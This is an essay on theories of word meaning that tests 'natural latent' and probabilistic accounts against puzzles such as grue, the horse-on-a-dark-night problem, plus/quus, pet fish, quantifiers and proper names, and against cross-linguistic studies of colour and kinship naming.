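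Some things are more eligible than others to be what a word refers to. Lewis mentions an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. One can refer to it, as he had just done, but a cat is a much better candidate. He ranks the class of silver things as more eligible than the class of metal things, and the class of green things lower still. The correct interpretation best balances the eligibility of what it assigns to words against how well it fits what people say and do. The formula "meaning is use plus naturalness" is useful, but Brian Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, calls it a fallible rule of thumb and denies that it was Lewis's theory.

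This rules out most shuffled interpretations. A random shuffle of the world's animals would make "dog" refer to a jumble of unrelated animals, such as whelks, herons and goats. But it doesn't settle whether "rabbit" refers to rabbits, rabbit stages or undetached rabbit parts. Lewis admitted in a footnote that the last two seem only slightly less eligible than rabbits, if at all. He was content with moderate indeterminacy.

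He proposed that physics discovers the most natural properties, such as mass and charge, and that other properties are more natural the shorter the chain of definitions connecting them to these. "Cat" needs a long chain, and an arbitrary class needs a much longer one. This measure has some odd results. For example, Pruss (2021) points out that "green" is very hard to define in terms of physics. An object can emit light of one colour and reflect another, as with a red LED that looks white when it is off, and the definition has to say how the two combine under normal conditions.

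Natural latents look like a promising replacement for the length of a definition. Temperature takes some work to define in terms of molecules, but it is an excellent natural latent over chunks of gas. We can recognize a cat from its head or its tail, however many pages it would take to define "cat" in terms of quarks. A property does well on this measure if we can use it to learn about other things, which seems closer to what Lewis wanted than the length of a definition. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell hoped for something like this, and asked how to find the joints in the world such that little is left to vary once we know them.

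### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which makes a good test. Thorn and Schurz (2024) define an object as grue if somebody examines it before a certain time $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. Let $t$ be the start of next year. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If past emeralds are a guide, should we expect the ones miners dig up next year to be green, or grue and therefore blue?

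*Green Emeralds, Grue Diamonds* warns that rejecting "grue" because its definition has an "or" in it doesn't really solve the problem. Goodman had a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before $t$ and green otherwise. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before $t$ and bleen otherwise, which also has an "or" in it. Pruss raises a further problem for a measure based on definitions, because some grue-like words are built from notions that are much simpler in terms of physics than "green" is.

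Natural latents can be tested in the same way. Suppose two learners have never seen an emerald. Both are certain that all the emeralds examined before $t$ share one colour, and that all the others share one colour. The table gives the probability each learner assigns to each combination of colours.

| Emeralds examined before $t$ | All other emeralds | Green learner | Grue learner |
|---|---|---|---|
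| Green | Green | ½ | 0 |
| Blue | Blue | ½ | 0 |
| Green | Blue | 0 | ½ |
| Blue | Green | 0 | ½ |

Whether emeralds are green or blue is an exact natural latent over the two groups for the green learner, and whether they are grue or bleen is one for the grue learner. Each latent carries one bit. The conditions for being a natural latent don't favor either learner, because they are applied to the learner's own probabilities, which already include the expectation that greenness or grueness will carry over from one group to the other.

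So a measure based on what Alice expects can't explain why she means green. Lewis warned against this kind of explanation. If we say that properties are natural because they feature in people's thoughts, we first need to know what people are thinking about, and he believed nobody could work that out while treating all properties as equally eligible.

A defender can use the world's actual regularities instead of Alice's expectations. Next year the miners will find green emeralds, and the grue learner will be wrong about every one. Natural latents over real frequencies would then be facts about emeralds, and a mind that tracked them would predict better than one that didn't. This is probably the best version of the idea, and it is close to what the natural abstraction hypothesis needs. But someone must still divide the facts into observables and decide which cases to count together. Any sequence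 of events is uniform in some vocabulary and irregular in another, and Gemes argues from Goodman's example that the claim that nature is uniform is incoherent if it is meant to be purely about the world.

Natural latents therefore depend on an assumption that some basic observables are more natural than others. Given a sensible set of these observables and their real frequencies, natural latents can explain why "temperature" and "cat" are better candidates than arbitrary classes, but not what makes the set sensible.

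### A horse on a dark night

The driver who mistook a fox for a dog illustrates what philosophers call the disjunction problem. In a common example, Alice sees a horse in a field on a dark night and says "cow". The problem is to explain why her cow variable stands for cows alone, rather than for cows or horses seen in the dark.

Probability theory provides part of an answer, because it distinguishes the value of a variable from somebody's estimate of it. Suppose Alice thinks that 90% of the large shapes in the field are cows. If she calls each one a "cow", she should expect to be wrong one time in ten. A model with a latent variable can therefore represent mistakes, which a simple link between horses and the word "cow" cannot. But this assumes that the variable is about cows. If it is about cows-or-dark-horses, she is right every time, so this strange interpretation does better on a simple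 test of fit.

We can compare them as natural latents with an example. Suppose there are 50 cows and 50 horses, and Alice first meets half of each at night, when she can see only a large shape, which she always calls a cow. By day she names every animal correctly. One possible pair of observables is how an animal looks the next morning and whether it moos or neighs. Another is how it looked when Alice first saw it and what she called it. The table shows the errors in bits, where a perfect natural latent has zero error.

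| Observables | Candidate meaning | Redundancy errors | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning look; moo or neigh | Cow | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Morning look; moo or neigh | Cow or dark horse | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 |
| First sight; what Alice said | Cow | 0.5 and 0.69 | 0.5 |
| First sight; what Alice said | Cow or dark horse | 0 and 0 | 0 |

"Cow" is perfect for predicting one part of an animal from another, while "cow or dark horse" is perfect for predicting what Alice says from what she sees, and neither works for the other task. The theory therefore gives a clear reason why Alice made a mistake, provided that something determines that her variable is supposed to track animals rather than her own reactions to them.

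### What is the cow variable for?

Fred Dretske, who based his theory of content on information, proposed in 1981 that a child's internal state gets its content during a learning period, while a teacher makes sure that it occurs only in response to cows. After that period, the state can misrepresent other things as cows. Critics replied that a horse on a dark night would also have activated the state during the lessons, had one turned up, so the state was never a reliable sign of cows alone. Dretske later put more weight on function. If learning gives a state control over behaviour because it indicates cows, then its function is to indicate cows, and it can fail to perform that function just as a heart can fail to pump blood.

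A probabilistic model can use a record of how it was corrected, which comes from parents for a child and from the training data for a trained network. But if all the lessons were in daylight, they fit both a simple meaning and a more complex one that differs only in the dark, so something still has to favour the simpler one.

Jerry Fodor proposed that a concept refers to the cause whose effect doesn't depend on the concept's other causes, but on which their effects depend. For example, horses on dark nights make Alice think "cow" only because cows do. If cows stopped having this effect, horses would stop too, since what they have in common with cows would no longer lead to the thought. But if better lighting stopped horses from having the effect, cows would still have it, so on Fodor's account the concept refers to cows.

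Fodor's test needs a causal model, not just a table of probabilities, because it concerns what would happen if somebody broke a connection. Such models are common, so the test is easy to borrow. It has difficulty with things that lie between Alice and the cow. Cows make her think "cow" only because certain patterns of light do, so by this test the word might refer to patterns of light. Fodor replied that no one pattern is essential. Alice can recognise a cow from the front, from behind, by its moo and in endless other ways, and the cow is what all these signs have in common. That is close to saying that the cow is a redundant variable, and it is one of the better reasons for thinking that natural latents are related to reference.

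It is also hard to explain why applying the concept to horses depends on applying it to cows, and not the reverse, without already assuming that the concept is about cows. Fodor hoped to specify this pattern of dependence without saying what produces it, and many readers found that unsatisfying.

Ruth Millikan explained the content of an internal state by its uses rather than its causes. On her view, the content is the condition that had to hold in the past for the systems that use the state to perform their function. A frog snaps at any small, dark, moving speck, including pellets thrown by a psychologist. But frogs' ancestors survived because enough of the specks were food, so the state that triggers the snap means food, and it is mistaken when the speck is a pellet. This also explains how a signal can be wrong most of the time. Beavers slap the water with their tails at the slightest disturbance,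 and other beavers dive. The slap still means danger, because diving helped beavers only when there was danger.

On this proposal, what matters about Alice's cow variable is how she uses it. If she fetches a bucket whenever the variable is on, she gets milk only if the animal is a cow, whether or not she met it at night. A probabilistic model can use this idea by including actions and their results. That gives a reason to use the observables in the top half of the last table, because success with the bucket correlates with how the animal looks in the morning, not with what Alice said the night before. Of the three proposals, this one adds the most to a theory of latent variables, because it helps answer which observables to use, a question the theory leaves open.

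Millikan's account faces three objections. A creature that came together by chance a moment ago, with a brain exactly like Alice's, would have no history and so no thoughts about cows, which many people find absurd. The account also needs to explain new concepts, which evolution can't have selected one by one. Millikan answers that learning mechanisms have the function of producing them. Finally, history doesn't distinguish properties that always occur together, since a habit that was useful with cordates (animals with hearts) was also useful with renates (animals with kidneys).

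### Plus and quus

Kripke raised a deeper problem about correctness, which he found in Wittgenstein. Suppose Alice has added many numbers, but never any as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant quus, a function that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. If so, the right answer is 5. Everything she has done so far fits both addition and quus, so Kripke asks what fact about her makes 125 correct.

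She can't appeal to the instructions she learned, such as "count both heaps together", because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. It also isn't enough that she is disposed to say 125, because a disposition shows only what she would say, not what she ought to say, and people are also disposed to make mistakes with long sums. She could never work out most sums anyway, because some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime.

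A Bayesian observer would have little trouble guessing what Alice means. Her past sums are equally likely whether she means plus or quus, so only the prior probabilities matter. If it takes 20 more bits to describe the exception in quus, and the observer halves the prior for each extra bit, plus starts out about a million times as probable as quus. This is a sensible way to guess, but the sceptic wants to know what fact about Alice would make the guess correct. Unless there is such a fact, evidence that she probably means plus is no use.

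Lewis thought that something makes plus, rather than quus, what Alice means. *New Work for a Theory of Universals* defends what he calls the naive solution, that adding means going on in the same way with large numbers. Quus "is worse by a disjunction", so it is less eligible as a meaning, and Alice means plus by default. She could mean quus, but only by doing something positive, such as deciding to tease philosophers. On this view, the simplicity of plus is part of what makes it her meaning, not just evidence that it is. This answer works if some properties really are more natural than others, so the difficulties with grue apply to it too.

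The sceptic's question also applies to the theorems. They begin with Alice's model, which assigns a probability to every combination of observations, including those she will never make. Another model could match it on everything she ever observes and differ on the rest. Wentworth and Lorell don't say what makes one of these models hers rather than the other, and for their purposes they don't have to. But someone who wants latent variables to explain meaning can't assume that Alice's brain has one definite model, because that is the same kind of fact as her meaning addition by "plus".

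Kripke's own response, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, was that no fact about Alice alone could answer the sceptic. We say that she means plus because her answers agree with ours often enough for us to rely on her everyday sums, and we correct her when they don't. The theorems are also about agreement between minds, so they may fit this account, but it works better for "plus" than for "water". In 1750 every speaker on Earth would have called a glass of XYZ "water" without being corrected, but if Putnam is right, they would all have been wrong.

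## Which words and phrases resist the account?

Most of the examples so far have been nouns like "dog", "cow" and "water". Latent variables suit these nouns because dogs, for example, resemble one another in many ways at once, so recognising something as a dog tells you a lot about it. But "fish" is the only noun of this kind in "Not every pet fish costs money", and people easily understand the whole sentence.

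### Pet fish

People find some members of a category more typical than others. For example, they are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a chicken is. Many psychologists explain this by treating a concept as a prototype, a set of features that members of the category tend to have. A thing belongs to the category if it has enough of these features. Like a latent variable for a cluster, a prototype summarises statistics, so an argument against prototypes may also count against latent variables.

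A typical pet is a dog or cat, and a typical fish is something like a trout, but a typical pet fish is a goldfish. Margolis and Laurence explain in *Concepts* that it is hard to see how anyone could work out the prototype for "pet fish" from the prototypes for "pet" and "fish". Yet people understand endless new phrases, so their concepts must combine somehow. Fodor and Lepore (1996), in *The Red Herring and the Pet Fish*, thought it "as near to certain as anything in cognitive science ever gets" that concepts don't have a statistical structure.

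They are right that typical features don't combine. Imagine a town with 1,000 pets and 10,000 fish, where 100 of the fish are pets. Suppose 95 of the pet fish live in tanks and no other animals do. Then 9.5% of pets and 0.95% of fish live in tanks, but 95% of pet fish do. In a second town with the same numbers of animals, the pet fish all live in garden ponds, while 95 pet lizards and 95 restaurant fish live in tanks. The percentages for pets and for fish are the same as in the first town, but no pet fish lives in a tank. So no formula could derive the features of pet fish from the features of pets and the features of fish.

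Someone with a full probabilistic model of either town doesn't need a formula, because they can suppose that an animal is both a pet and a fish and see where the model predicts it lives. The words supply the two conditions, which combine easily, and the prediction that the animal lives in a tank comes from background knowledge.

*Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, by the cognitive scientists Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg, builds a general theory along these lines. It treats concepts as functions in a programming language that can make random choices. In its model of table tennis, each player's strength is a random draw from a bell curve. Players are lazy in 10% of games and then play at half strength, and the team with the greater total strength wins. These few definitions cover any number of players, teams and tournaments. When people judged players' strength from tournament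 results, the model's predictions correlated with their judgments at 0.98. With the same definitions, the correlation was still 0.97 after a commentator revealed that a certain player had been lazy in a certain game.

On this theory, a sentence gives the listener a condition to update on. This also works for phrases that have no prototype, such as Fodor's "grandmothers most of whose grandchildren are married to dentists". These women surely have no natural latent either, but a listener can build the condition from "grandmother", "married" and "dentist".

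Some phrases can't be explained by a pair of conditions alone, one for each word. A purple jacket is both purple and a jacket, but an ocean book isn't both an ocean and a book. Lake and Murphy (2021), in *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*, point out that an ocean view is a view of the ocean, while an ocean wave is part of it, so listeners have to use what they know to find the right relation. They also describe an experiment in which Murphy gave people 18 phrases, each paired with a feature, such as "empty stores" with losing money. For 15 of the phrases, people rated the feature as more typical of the whole phrase than of either part. Neither stores nor empty things typically lose money, but people can use their knowledge of how shops work to see why empty stores do.

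Experiments by the psychologist James Hampton are harder to reconcile with probability theory. In *Compositionality and Concepts*, Hampton (2017) describes asking 36 people which of 43 activities were sports and which were games. Four weeks later, they judged which were "sports which are games" or "games which are sports". They accepted 54% of the activities they had called sports but not games, and 25% of those they had called games but not sports. Carelessness alone doesn't explain these results, because they made the opposite error less often, rejecting only 11% of the activities they had put in both categories.

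In another study, people watched a video of a man smoking while doing something that barely counted as walking. All of them agreed that he was smoking and 39% that he was walking, but 70% agreed that he was smoking and walking. These figures can't be probabilities, because two things can't both be true more often than one of them is. The 70% is almost exactly the average of the other two figures. Hampton suggests that people pool the features of both concepts and judge whether the example has enough of them in total, so that being an excellent example of smoking makes up for being a poor example of walking.

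In *Prototypes as Compositional Components of Concepts*, the philosopher Guillermo Del Pinal says he thinks prototypes can combine properly if context first selects which of their features to use. He suggests that in "pet fish", "pet" contributes the idea of decoration more than companionship, and "fish" contributes the look of a small ornamental fish. On his account, people infer that the fish lives in a tank afterwards, by slower reasoning. Hampton and Jönsson, in *Typicality and Compositionality*, concede that prototypes don't strictly combine, but argue that they can explain just as much as if they did.

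"Pet fish" is not a serious problem for a latent-variable theory, as long as it adds rules for combining conditions. The smoking man is a problem if people's answers reflect what "and" means, but people may instead be judging how well the whole description fits.

### Not, every and if

There is no cluster for "not a dog", because the things that are not dogs, such as teapots, earthquakes and prime numbers, share nothing useful for prediction. The word "not" is even less likely to have a cluster, since it works equally well with "red" and "raining". A variable for whether something is a dog already has "no" as one of its values, and a listener who hears "not" chooses the opposite value.

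Lake and Murphy describe a neural network from 2020 that lacked this general operation. It learned to follow instructions such as "find not the ball" with 20 kinds of object in a simple grid world. With new kinds of object, it succeeded less than half the time. Systems have improved greatly since then, but the failure illustrates the difference between learning what to do about particular objects and learning "not".

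"Every" raises a similar problem. Medieval logicians tried to say what phrases like "all men" and "some dogs" stand for. There is no obvious candidate for "no sailors", even if "all men" stands for the set of men and "some dogs" for a particular dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Generalized Quantifiers* cites a proof that no systematic theory can assign individuals, or sets of individuals, even to all phrases of the forms "all A" and "some B".

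Modern semantics treats these words as relations between sets, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005) explains. Write $|A \cap B|$ for the number of As that are Bs, and $|A - B|$ for the number that are not. Then

$$\text{every}(A,B) \iff |A-B|=0,$$
$$\text{some}(A,B) \iff |A\cap B|>0,$$
$$\text{most}(A,B) \iff |A\cap B|>|A-B|.$$

If three of the five dogs on a street bark, most of them bark but not every one does. It doesn't matter which three bark, or that they are dogs. So Putnam's shuffle, which changed what "Rex" and "is a dog" referred to, has no effect on "some" and "every".

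"If" often seems to be an instruction for using a model. Suppose one billiard ball hits another, which then rolls through a gate. To work out whether the second ball would have gone through if the first hadn't hit it, Goodman and colleagues use a model in which no variable corresponds to "if". They use what actually happened to estimate everything they didn't observe, then change the model so that the collision doesn't happen, and then run it forward again to see where the ball goes.

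Theories of concepts fit together well with logical theories of quantifying words like "some". The computational linguist Guy Emerson represents the meaning of a word like "pepper" or "red" as a classifier, which sorts things into those the word is true of and those it isn't. Emerson's *Autoencoding Pixies* (2020) explains how logic can then determine whether some peppers are red. His *Linguists Who Use Probabilistic Models Love Them* (2020) combines vague predicates with precise quantifiers. The division between quantifying words and other words may not be completely clean. Abrusán, Asher and Van de Cruys argue that quantifying words also have some ordinary lexical content, which shows up in their patterns of use.

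Logical words need a different theory from words like "dog". The theorems about natural latents can't provide it, because they are about Bayesian agents, who already use "and" and "not" whenever they work out a probability.

### Red, large and fake

Wentworth and Lorell had two models of nouns and noticed that they couldn't both be complete. One uses a natural latent across the features of a single object, and the other uses one across many objects. In *Interoperable High Level Structures*, which they call a rough dump of their thoughts, they suggest that the many-object model suits nouns and the single-object model suits adjectives.

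Their example of a noun is "mai tai". Careful study of one or two of these cocktails would reveal their general chemical composition, and once you know that, you learn little more about one mai tai by studying another. For adjectives, they consider the colour of a car, which you can tell from almost any small part of its body. The colour is therefore a natural latent over the parts.

But this gives only the colour of one car, while "red" applies to apples too. One of Wentworth and Lorell's two ideas for connecting them is to imagine a mystery object that is the apple with some probability and the car otherwise. If a latent variable stays natural over the mystery object's parts whatever that probability is, it is also natural over the apple's parts and the car's parts separately. Colour could be such a variable, with "red" as one of its values. This idea assumes that the parts of an apple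 and the parts of a car are already comparable.

The other idea is to find features of many different objects that share a single natural latent for redness. It is unclear how this would work, since you can't infer anything about the colour of the car outside from the colour of an apple in the kitchen. The objects might share general facts about what red surfaces are like, but you can't work out from those facts which objects are red.

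Wentworth and Lorell also don't know whether redness should be natural given that something is an apple, or whether the apples should form a cluster given their colours. For "large", the noun seems to come first. Hampton notes that a large ant is smaller than a small elephant, so a listener has to compare the ant with other ants. A probabilistic model can easily make this comparison, but "large" is then an operation on other variables rather than a variable itself. "Fake" differs even more from "red", because a fake gun isn't a gun.

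Wentworth and Lorell expect minds to agree less on adjectives, even simple ones, than on nouns. "Red" depends on human eyes, and may not be a natural concept for people blind from birth, or for aliens or AI systems with different senses. By contrast, a mind would have to miss many differences at once to fail to distinguish two kinds of object.

### Proper names

A child has two identical teddy bears and calls one of them Bruno. Overnight, somebody swaps them. If the child picks up the other bear in the morning and says "This is Bruno", the statement is false, though nobody could tell by looking. A variable for what a bear is like has the same value for both bears, so it can't capture the meaning of a name that refers to only one of them.

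The programming language that Goodman and colleagues use has symbols, which are suitable for this. The symbol for Bob has no properties except that it is equal to itself and to no other symbol. Functions then attach information to it. For example, a function for eye colour chooses a colour for Bob at random the first time the program needs one, and stores it for later use. The speaker can revise every belief about Bob and still be thinking about the same person, as Kripke's example of Gödel requires.

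Names therefore have to be represented by labels that latent variables can attach to, not by latent variables themselves. But a label that is merely distinct from every other label doesn't yet refer to anybody, so a causal theory like Kripke's has to explain how it comes to refer to a particular person.

### Words with several related senses

Cooks sometimes count squid and oysters as fish, and the fishing industry used to include whales, while biologists don't treat fish as a single branch of the tree of life. The word "on" is even harder to explain, since a cup is on the table, paint is on a shirt, Harry is on holiday and a train is on platform 2. In French, "sur le train" suggests being on the roof, as a French friend pointed out when Hampton used the phrase to describe travelling to Paris.

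The simplest addition is to let a word attach to several variables and use context to determine which one it means. Condensation can explain why the cook and the biologist have different variables, because they ask different questions. But it can't explain why English uses the same preposition for tables and holidays while French doesn't, which requires the history of the languages.

Choosing a sense doesn't remove all the uncertainty either. Hampton and colleagues asked people to classify borderline cases in eight categories, such as furniture, fish and sport. Some people had no particular context, while others imagined sorting items for a catalogue or a library index, or advising a government agency whose decisions would have serious consequences. Context made almost no difference to how much people disagreed or changed their minds a few weeks later. In every group, an item's typicality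 best predicted whether people would include it. A theory of word meaning should therefore allow for borderline cases even when everyone knows which sense the speaker intends.

### Strong, lazy and wrong

The account can handle some abstract words. We can't see a table tennis player's strength, but it explains who wins, and laziness explains some surprising defeats. Similarly, we never observe what people want or believe, but we infer it because it explains many different things they do. Latent variables arguably suit words like these better than they suit "teacup".

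Moral words are harder for the account to explain. Suppose Alice and Bob agree about everything that will happen if a farmer kills a pig, including what the pig will feel and how the neighbours will react. They may still disagree about whether killing the pig is wrong. If "wrong" stood for a latent variable that explains what they observe, it is hard to see what they could be disagreeing about. Either they have attached the word to different variables and are talking past each other, or one of them has made a mistake about the facts.

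"Wrong" can't just apply to whatever most people disapprove of, even though disapproval is a suitable thing to predict. If it did, anyone who condemned slavery in a society that approved of it would have been mistaken about what the word applied to. Words such as "cruel" may be partly about observable patterns, but "wrong" seems to need a different theory. Some philosophers think moral words express attitudes or guide action, and others think they refer to moral facts. The theorems don't help us choose between these views.

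### Money

When a government withdraws an old banknote, the paper doesn't change, but shops stop accepting it. So nobody could find out what money is by studying the paper, and it is more useful to look at how shopkeepers behave. If the baker accepts a note, the garage probably will too, but once you know that people generally accept it, you learn little more about the garage from the baker's decision. Being generally accepted is therefore a good natural latent over what different shopkeepers do.

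A banknote's value is an unusual variable because it depends on people's concepts, whereas Alice and Bob's beliefs about a football match don't affect who won. The banknote is worth something only because people expect others to treat it as money, so a model of money has to include those expectations.

The account also has to include rules. A perfectly forged banknote would be accepted in every shop, but it isn't real money, because of where it came from. Hampton observes that words with an important role in regulating society, like "US dollar" and "British citizen", tend to have explicit legal definitions, while most other words resist definition.

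Courts sometimes have to define a word. In 2015 the English Bridge Union took Sport England to court for refusing to recognise bridge as a sport. Recognition would have made bridge eligible for lottery grants. The arguments included how much physical activity bridge involves compared with rifle shooting. A good model of lawyers and card games might predict the judge's decision, but the judge had to make the decision rather than predict it. For words like "sport", the account needs variables for what people accept and a theory of how rules and institutions give things their status.

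### Five things people do with words

Lake and Murphy list five things that any psychological theory of word meaning should explain. They wrote the list to assess the language systems of their day, such as GPT-2, and concluded that those systems fell short. That conclusion is now dated, but the list is still a useful test for theories of latent variables.

| What people do | Lake and Murphy's example | What latent variables offer |
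|---|---|---|
| Describe what they perceive | "That knife is in the wrong place." | A variable for knives, but not a standard for the right place |
| Choose words to suit their goals | "I am looking for a knife to cut the butter." | Beliefs about knives, but no goals |
| Respond to requests | "Pick up the knife carefully." | Predictions about what the knife will do, but no reason to act |
| Combine concepts in new ways | "The apple train left the orchard." | Knowledge about trains and orchards, but no rules for combining words |
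| Change their beliefs because of what they hear | "Sharks are fish but dolphins are mammals." | A good explanation, once the listener has worked out what the sentence means |

Natural latents and condensation describe minds that predict or answer questions, so it is not surprising that they leave out goals. Other probabilistic models include goals. Goodman and colleagues extend their table tennis model so that players decide whether to try hard. Each player imagines that their team will win and works out what they would probably have to do for that to happen, with a bias against unnecessary effort. A player who faces a weak team may then choose to be lazy.

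The list is also easier for theories of latent variables to satisfy because Lake and Murphy deliberately leave out contradictions and the way quantifiers interact. A theory could therefore pass all five tests without explaining the word "every".

### "That knife is dirty"

Somebody at dinner says "That knife is dirty", and another person fetches a clean one. The sentence describes the knife, but the speaker also conveys a request. Paul Grice called this kind of implied meaning an implicature. The listener works it out by assuming that the speaker had a reason for mentioning the knife.

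A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction. "That knife is dirty, but don't get up, I'm about to wash it" makes sense, whereas "That knife is dirty, but it's completely clean" does not. This test only partly answers Demski's question about which of a listener's inferences belong to the literal meaning, because "That knife is dirty, but it weighs nothing" also sounds absurd, and having weight is hardly part of what "knife" means.

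Latent variables can represent what the listener learns about the knife. To explain the clean replacement, the theory also needs a model of the speaker as someone who chooses words for a purpose. Goodman and colleagues add this model as a layer of inference on top of literal meaning.

Some of the evidence about how concepts combine may instead be evidence about implicature. In one experiment, people rated how likely sentences were to be true on a scale from 1 to 10. Sentences like "Ducks have webbed feet" scored 8.3 on average, those like "Baby ducks have webbed feet" 7, and those like "Peruvian baby ducks have webbed feet" 6.5. The experimenters concluded that phrases don't simply inherit the typical features of their nouns. Del Pinal replies that participants may have assumed there was a reason for mentioning Peru, perhaps that Peruvian ducks are unusual.

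Listeners can add only so much to the literal meaning of a sentence. Del Pinal borrows an example from the linguist Nicholas Asher, "Mary stopped the apple". A speaker who said this would most sensibly mean that Mary stopped eating the apple, and a listener might well guess that, but the sentence can't mean that in English. So a theory that equated the meaning of a sentence with whatever a good Bayesian would infer from hearing it would give the wrong answer.

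## Do human languages divide the world as the models predict?

English has separate words for "hand" and "arm", for "wood" and "tree", and for "air" and "wind". Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) point out in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* that some other languages have a single word for each pair. If the structure of the world determines which concepts people form, and words label those concepts, unrelated languages should mostly make the same distinctions.

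Vocabulary is only indirect evidence about concepts, though, since people have many concepts they have no word for. For example, someone whose language has one word for hand and arm can still tell the two apart.

### 330 colour chips

Colours vary continuously, so there is no obvious physical boundary between red and orange. Brent Berlin and Paul Kay nevertheless proposed in 1969 that all languages obey common constraints on colour naming and add colour words in a partly fixed order. In their account, a language first separates dark from light, then adds red, then green and yellow, then blue. To test this, the World Color Survey asked an average of 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages to name the same 330 colour chips, as Kay and Cook describe in *World Color Survey*.

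Kay and Regier (2003) tested the rival view that colour categories are largely arbitrary products of particular languages. On this view, the only constraints are very loose ones, such as that a single colour word can't cover two unconnected regions of colour.

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed a much stricter principle, that a natural concept is a convex region of a conceptual space. The dimensions of such a space are qualities such as hue or size, and distances in it represent how different things are. A region is convex if, for any two points in it, the straight line between them also lies in it. A crescent is connected but not convex, because the line between its tips passes outside it.

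If people classify things by comparing them with typical examples, we would expect convex regions. Suppose everyone gives a colour the name of the nearest typical colour. The points nearer to typical red than to typical green all lie on one side of a flat boundary halfway between the two. The region called "red" is what remains after making one such cut for each of the other typical colours, and flat cuts through a convex shape always leave a convex shape.

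Jäger (2009), in *Natural color categories are convex sets*, used the survey data to test Gärdenfors's hypothesis that colour categories are convex in all languages. He first reduced the answers to a small set of dominant patterns, then placed the categories in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between similar colours roughly matches how different they look. The results supported the hypothesis, but because he had simplified the data, they apply to each language's main pattern and not to every speaker's answers.

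Convex categories also seem easier to learn. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) describes an experiment in which artificial neural networks learned invented colour vocabularies. The more convex the vocabulary, the more accurately the networks named colours they had not seen. Adults and baboons also learn convex rules more easily than non-convex ones.

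Convexity rules out a vast number of possible colour words but still allows too many. A language with two colour words and a language with eleven can both satisfy it, wherever they put the boundaries.

### How many colour words are worth having?

Zaslavsky and colleagues tried to explain both the number of colour words and their positions. In their model, a speaker sees a chip and has an approximate colour in mind. This meaning $M$ is a bell-shaped probability distribution over colours, centred on the chip, because people can't distinguish very similar shades. The speaker chooses a word $W$, and the listener infers from it how likely each colour $U$ is.

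A vocabulary's complexity is $I(M;W)$, the number of bits that a word carries about what the speaker had in mind. Its accuracy is $I(W;U)$, the number of bits it gives the listener about the colour. The best vocabulary is the one that minimises

$$F_\beta = I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U),$$

where $\beta$ is how many bits of complexity it is worth accepting for one more bit of accuracy. This trade-off is the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999.

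If a single word covers all colours, complexity and accuracy are both zero. This is the best vocabulary when $\beta$ is 1 or less, because a word can't carry more information about the colour than about the speaker's meaning. As $\beta$ rises above 1, the best vocabulary divides colours into more and more categories. A new category usually starts as a word that speakers sometimes use in a region of colours where other words are more common. This may be why speakers of some languages disagree about what to call blue things.

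The value of $\beta$ that best fitted each language averaged 1.03 and hardly varied, so small differences in the trade-off accounted for much of the difference between languages. The languages were also close to the theoretical limit. To check that this wasn't true of almost any sensible vocabulary, Zaslavsky and colleagues created 39 variants of each language by shifting its categories around the colour circle. The real vocabulary had a better trade-off than all 39 variants in 93% of languages, and a better one than most of them in the rest.

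Shifting the categories keeps their number and arrangement, so this is good evidence that languages don't put their boundaries just anywhere. It shows less clearly why some places are better. The real vocabularies could do better because human colour vision is uneven or because people need to talk about some colours more than others, and the model includes both. Zaslavsky and colleagues had no record of how often people talk about each colour, so they estimated it from the naming data. They tested the model on languages they had left out of the estimate, but an estimate of need based on how languages name colours will still tend to favour naming them that way. When they assumed that people need every colour equally, the average mismatch between real and ideal vocabularies rose from 0.18 to 0.39, where 0 is a perfect match.

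According to *Do we feel colours?*, a review of research on colour and emotion, all known languages have more basic words for warm colours than for cool ones, probably because people need to talk about warm colours more. But the review also notes that people can detect smaller physical differences between warm colours, so vision could explain part of the pattern.

The model fails most clearly on yellow. It predicts that yellow gets a word of its own first, followed by black, white and red, but the languages with the fewest colour words have words for black, white and red and no dominant word for yellow.

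### What if colours came in separate kinds?

The bottleneck gives a very different result for the two newspapers that share only the winner of a match. Let $M$ be what Alice has read in the first newspaper and $U$ be the contents of the second, which Bob wants to know about. If Alice's word names the winner, its complexity and accuracy are both 1 bit, so $F_\beta = 1-\beta$.

No other vocabulary can beat this when $\beta$ is above 1. A word's complexity is at least as great as its accuracy, so

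$$F_\beta \ge (1-\beta)\,I(W;U),$$

and the accuracy can't exceed 1 bit because that is all the newspapers share. So speakers who value accuracy slightly and speakers who value it enormously should end up with the same two words. For colours there is no such stopping point, and a higher $\beta$ keeps producing finer distinctions.

The theory of natural latents therefore predicts that languages should agree where things come in sharply separate kinds, whatever their speakers' priorities, and differ where the variation is continuous. Colour varies continuously, so colour naming is a poor test of the theory, although it is the area researchers have studied most.

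Animals and household objects would be better tests. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the bottleneck model to containers and animal names. It finds that a series of efficient vocabularies reproduces parts of the order in which languages seem to add general words for animals. *Translation from the Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026) reports preliminary results in which people's translations of spatial prepositions were more efficient than random or deliberately altered ones.

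### Grandmothers

Languages group relatives in very different ways, even though relatives are separate individuals and who gave birth to whom doesn't depend on language. Charles Kemp and Terry Regier studied these differences in 2012 using a trade-off like the one for colours. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) explains that they measured a system's complexity by the length of its shortest description.

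Defining the English words for close relatives, excluding cousins, takes 15 rules, starting from ideas such as "parent" and "female". Northern Paiute, an indigenous language of the western United States, needs 24, but its words are more precise. An English speaker who says "my grandmother" could mean either of two women, so if both are equally likely, the listener still lacks one bit of information. Northern Paiute has separate words for a mother's mother and a father's mother.

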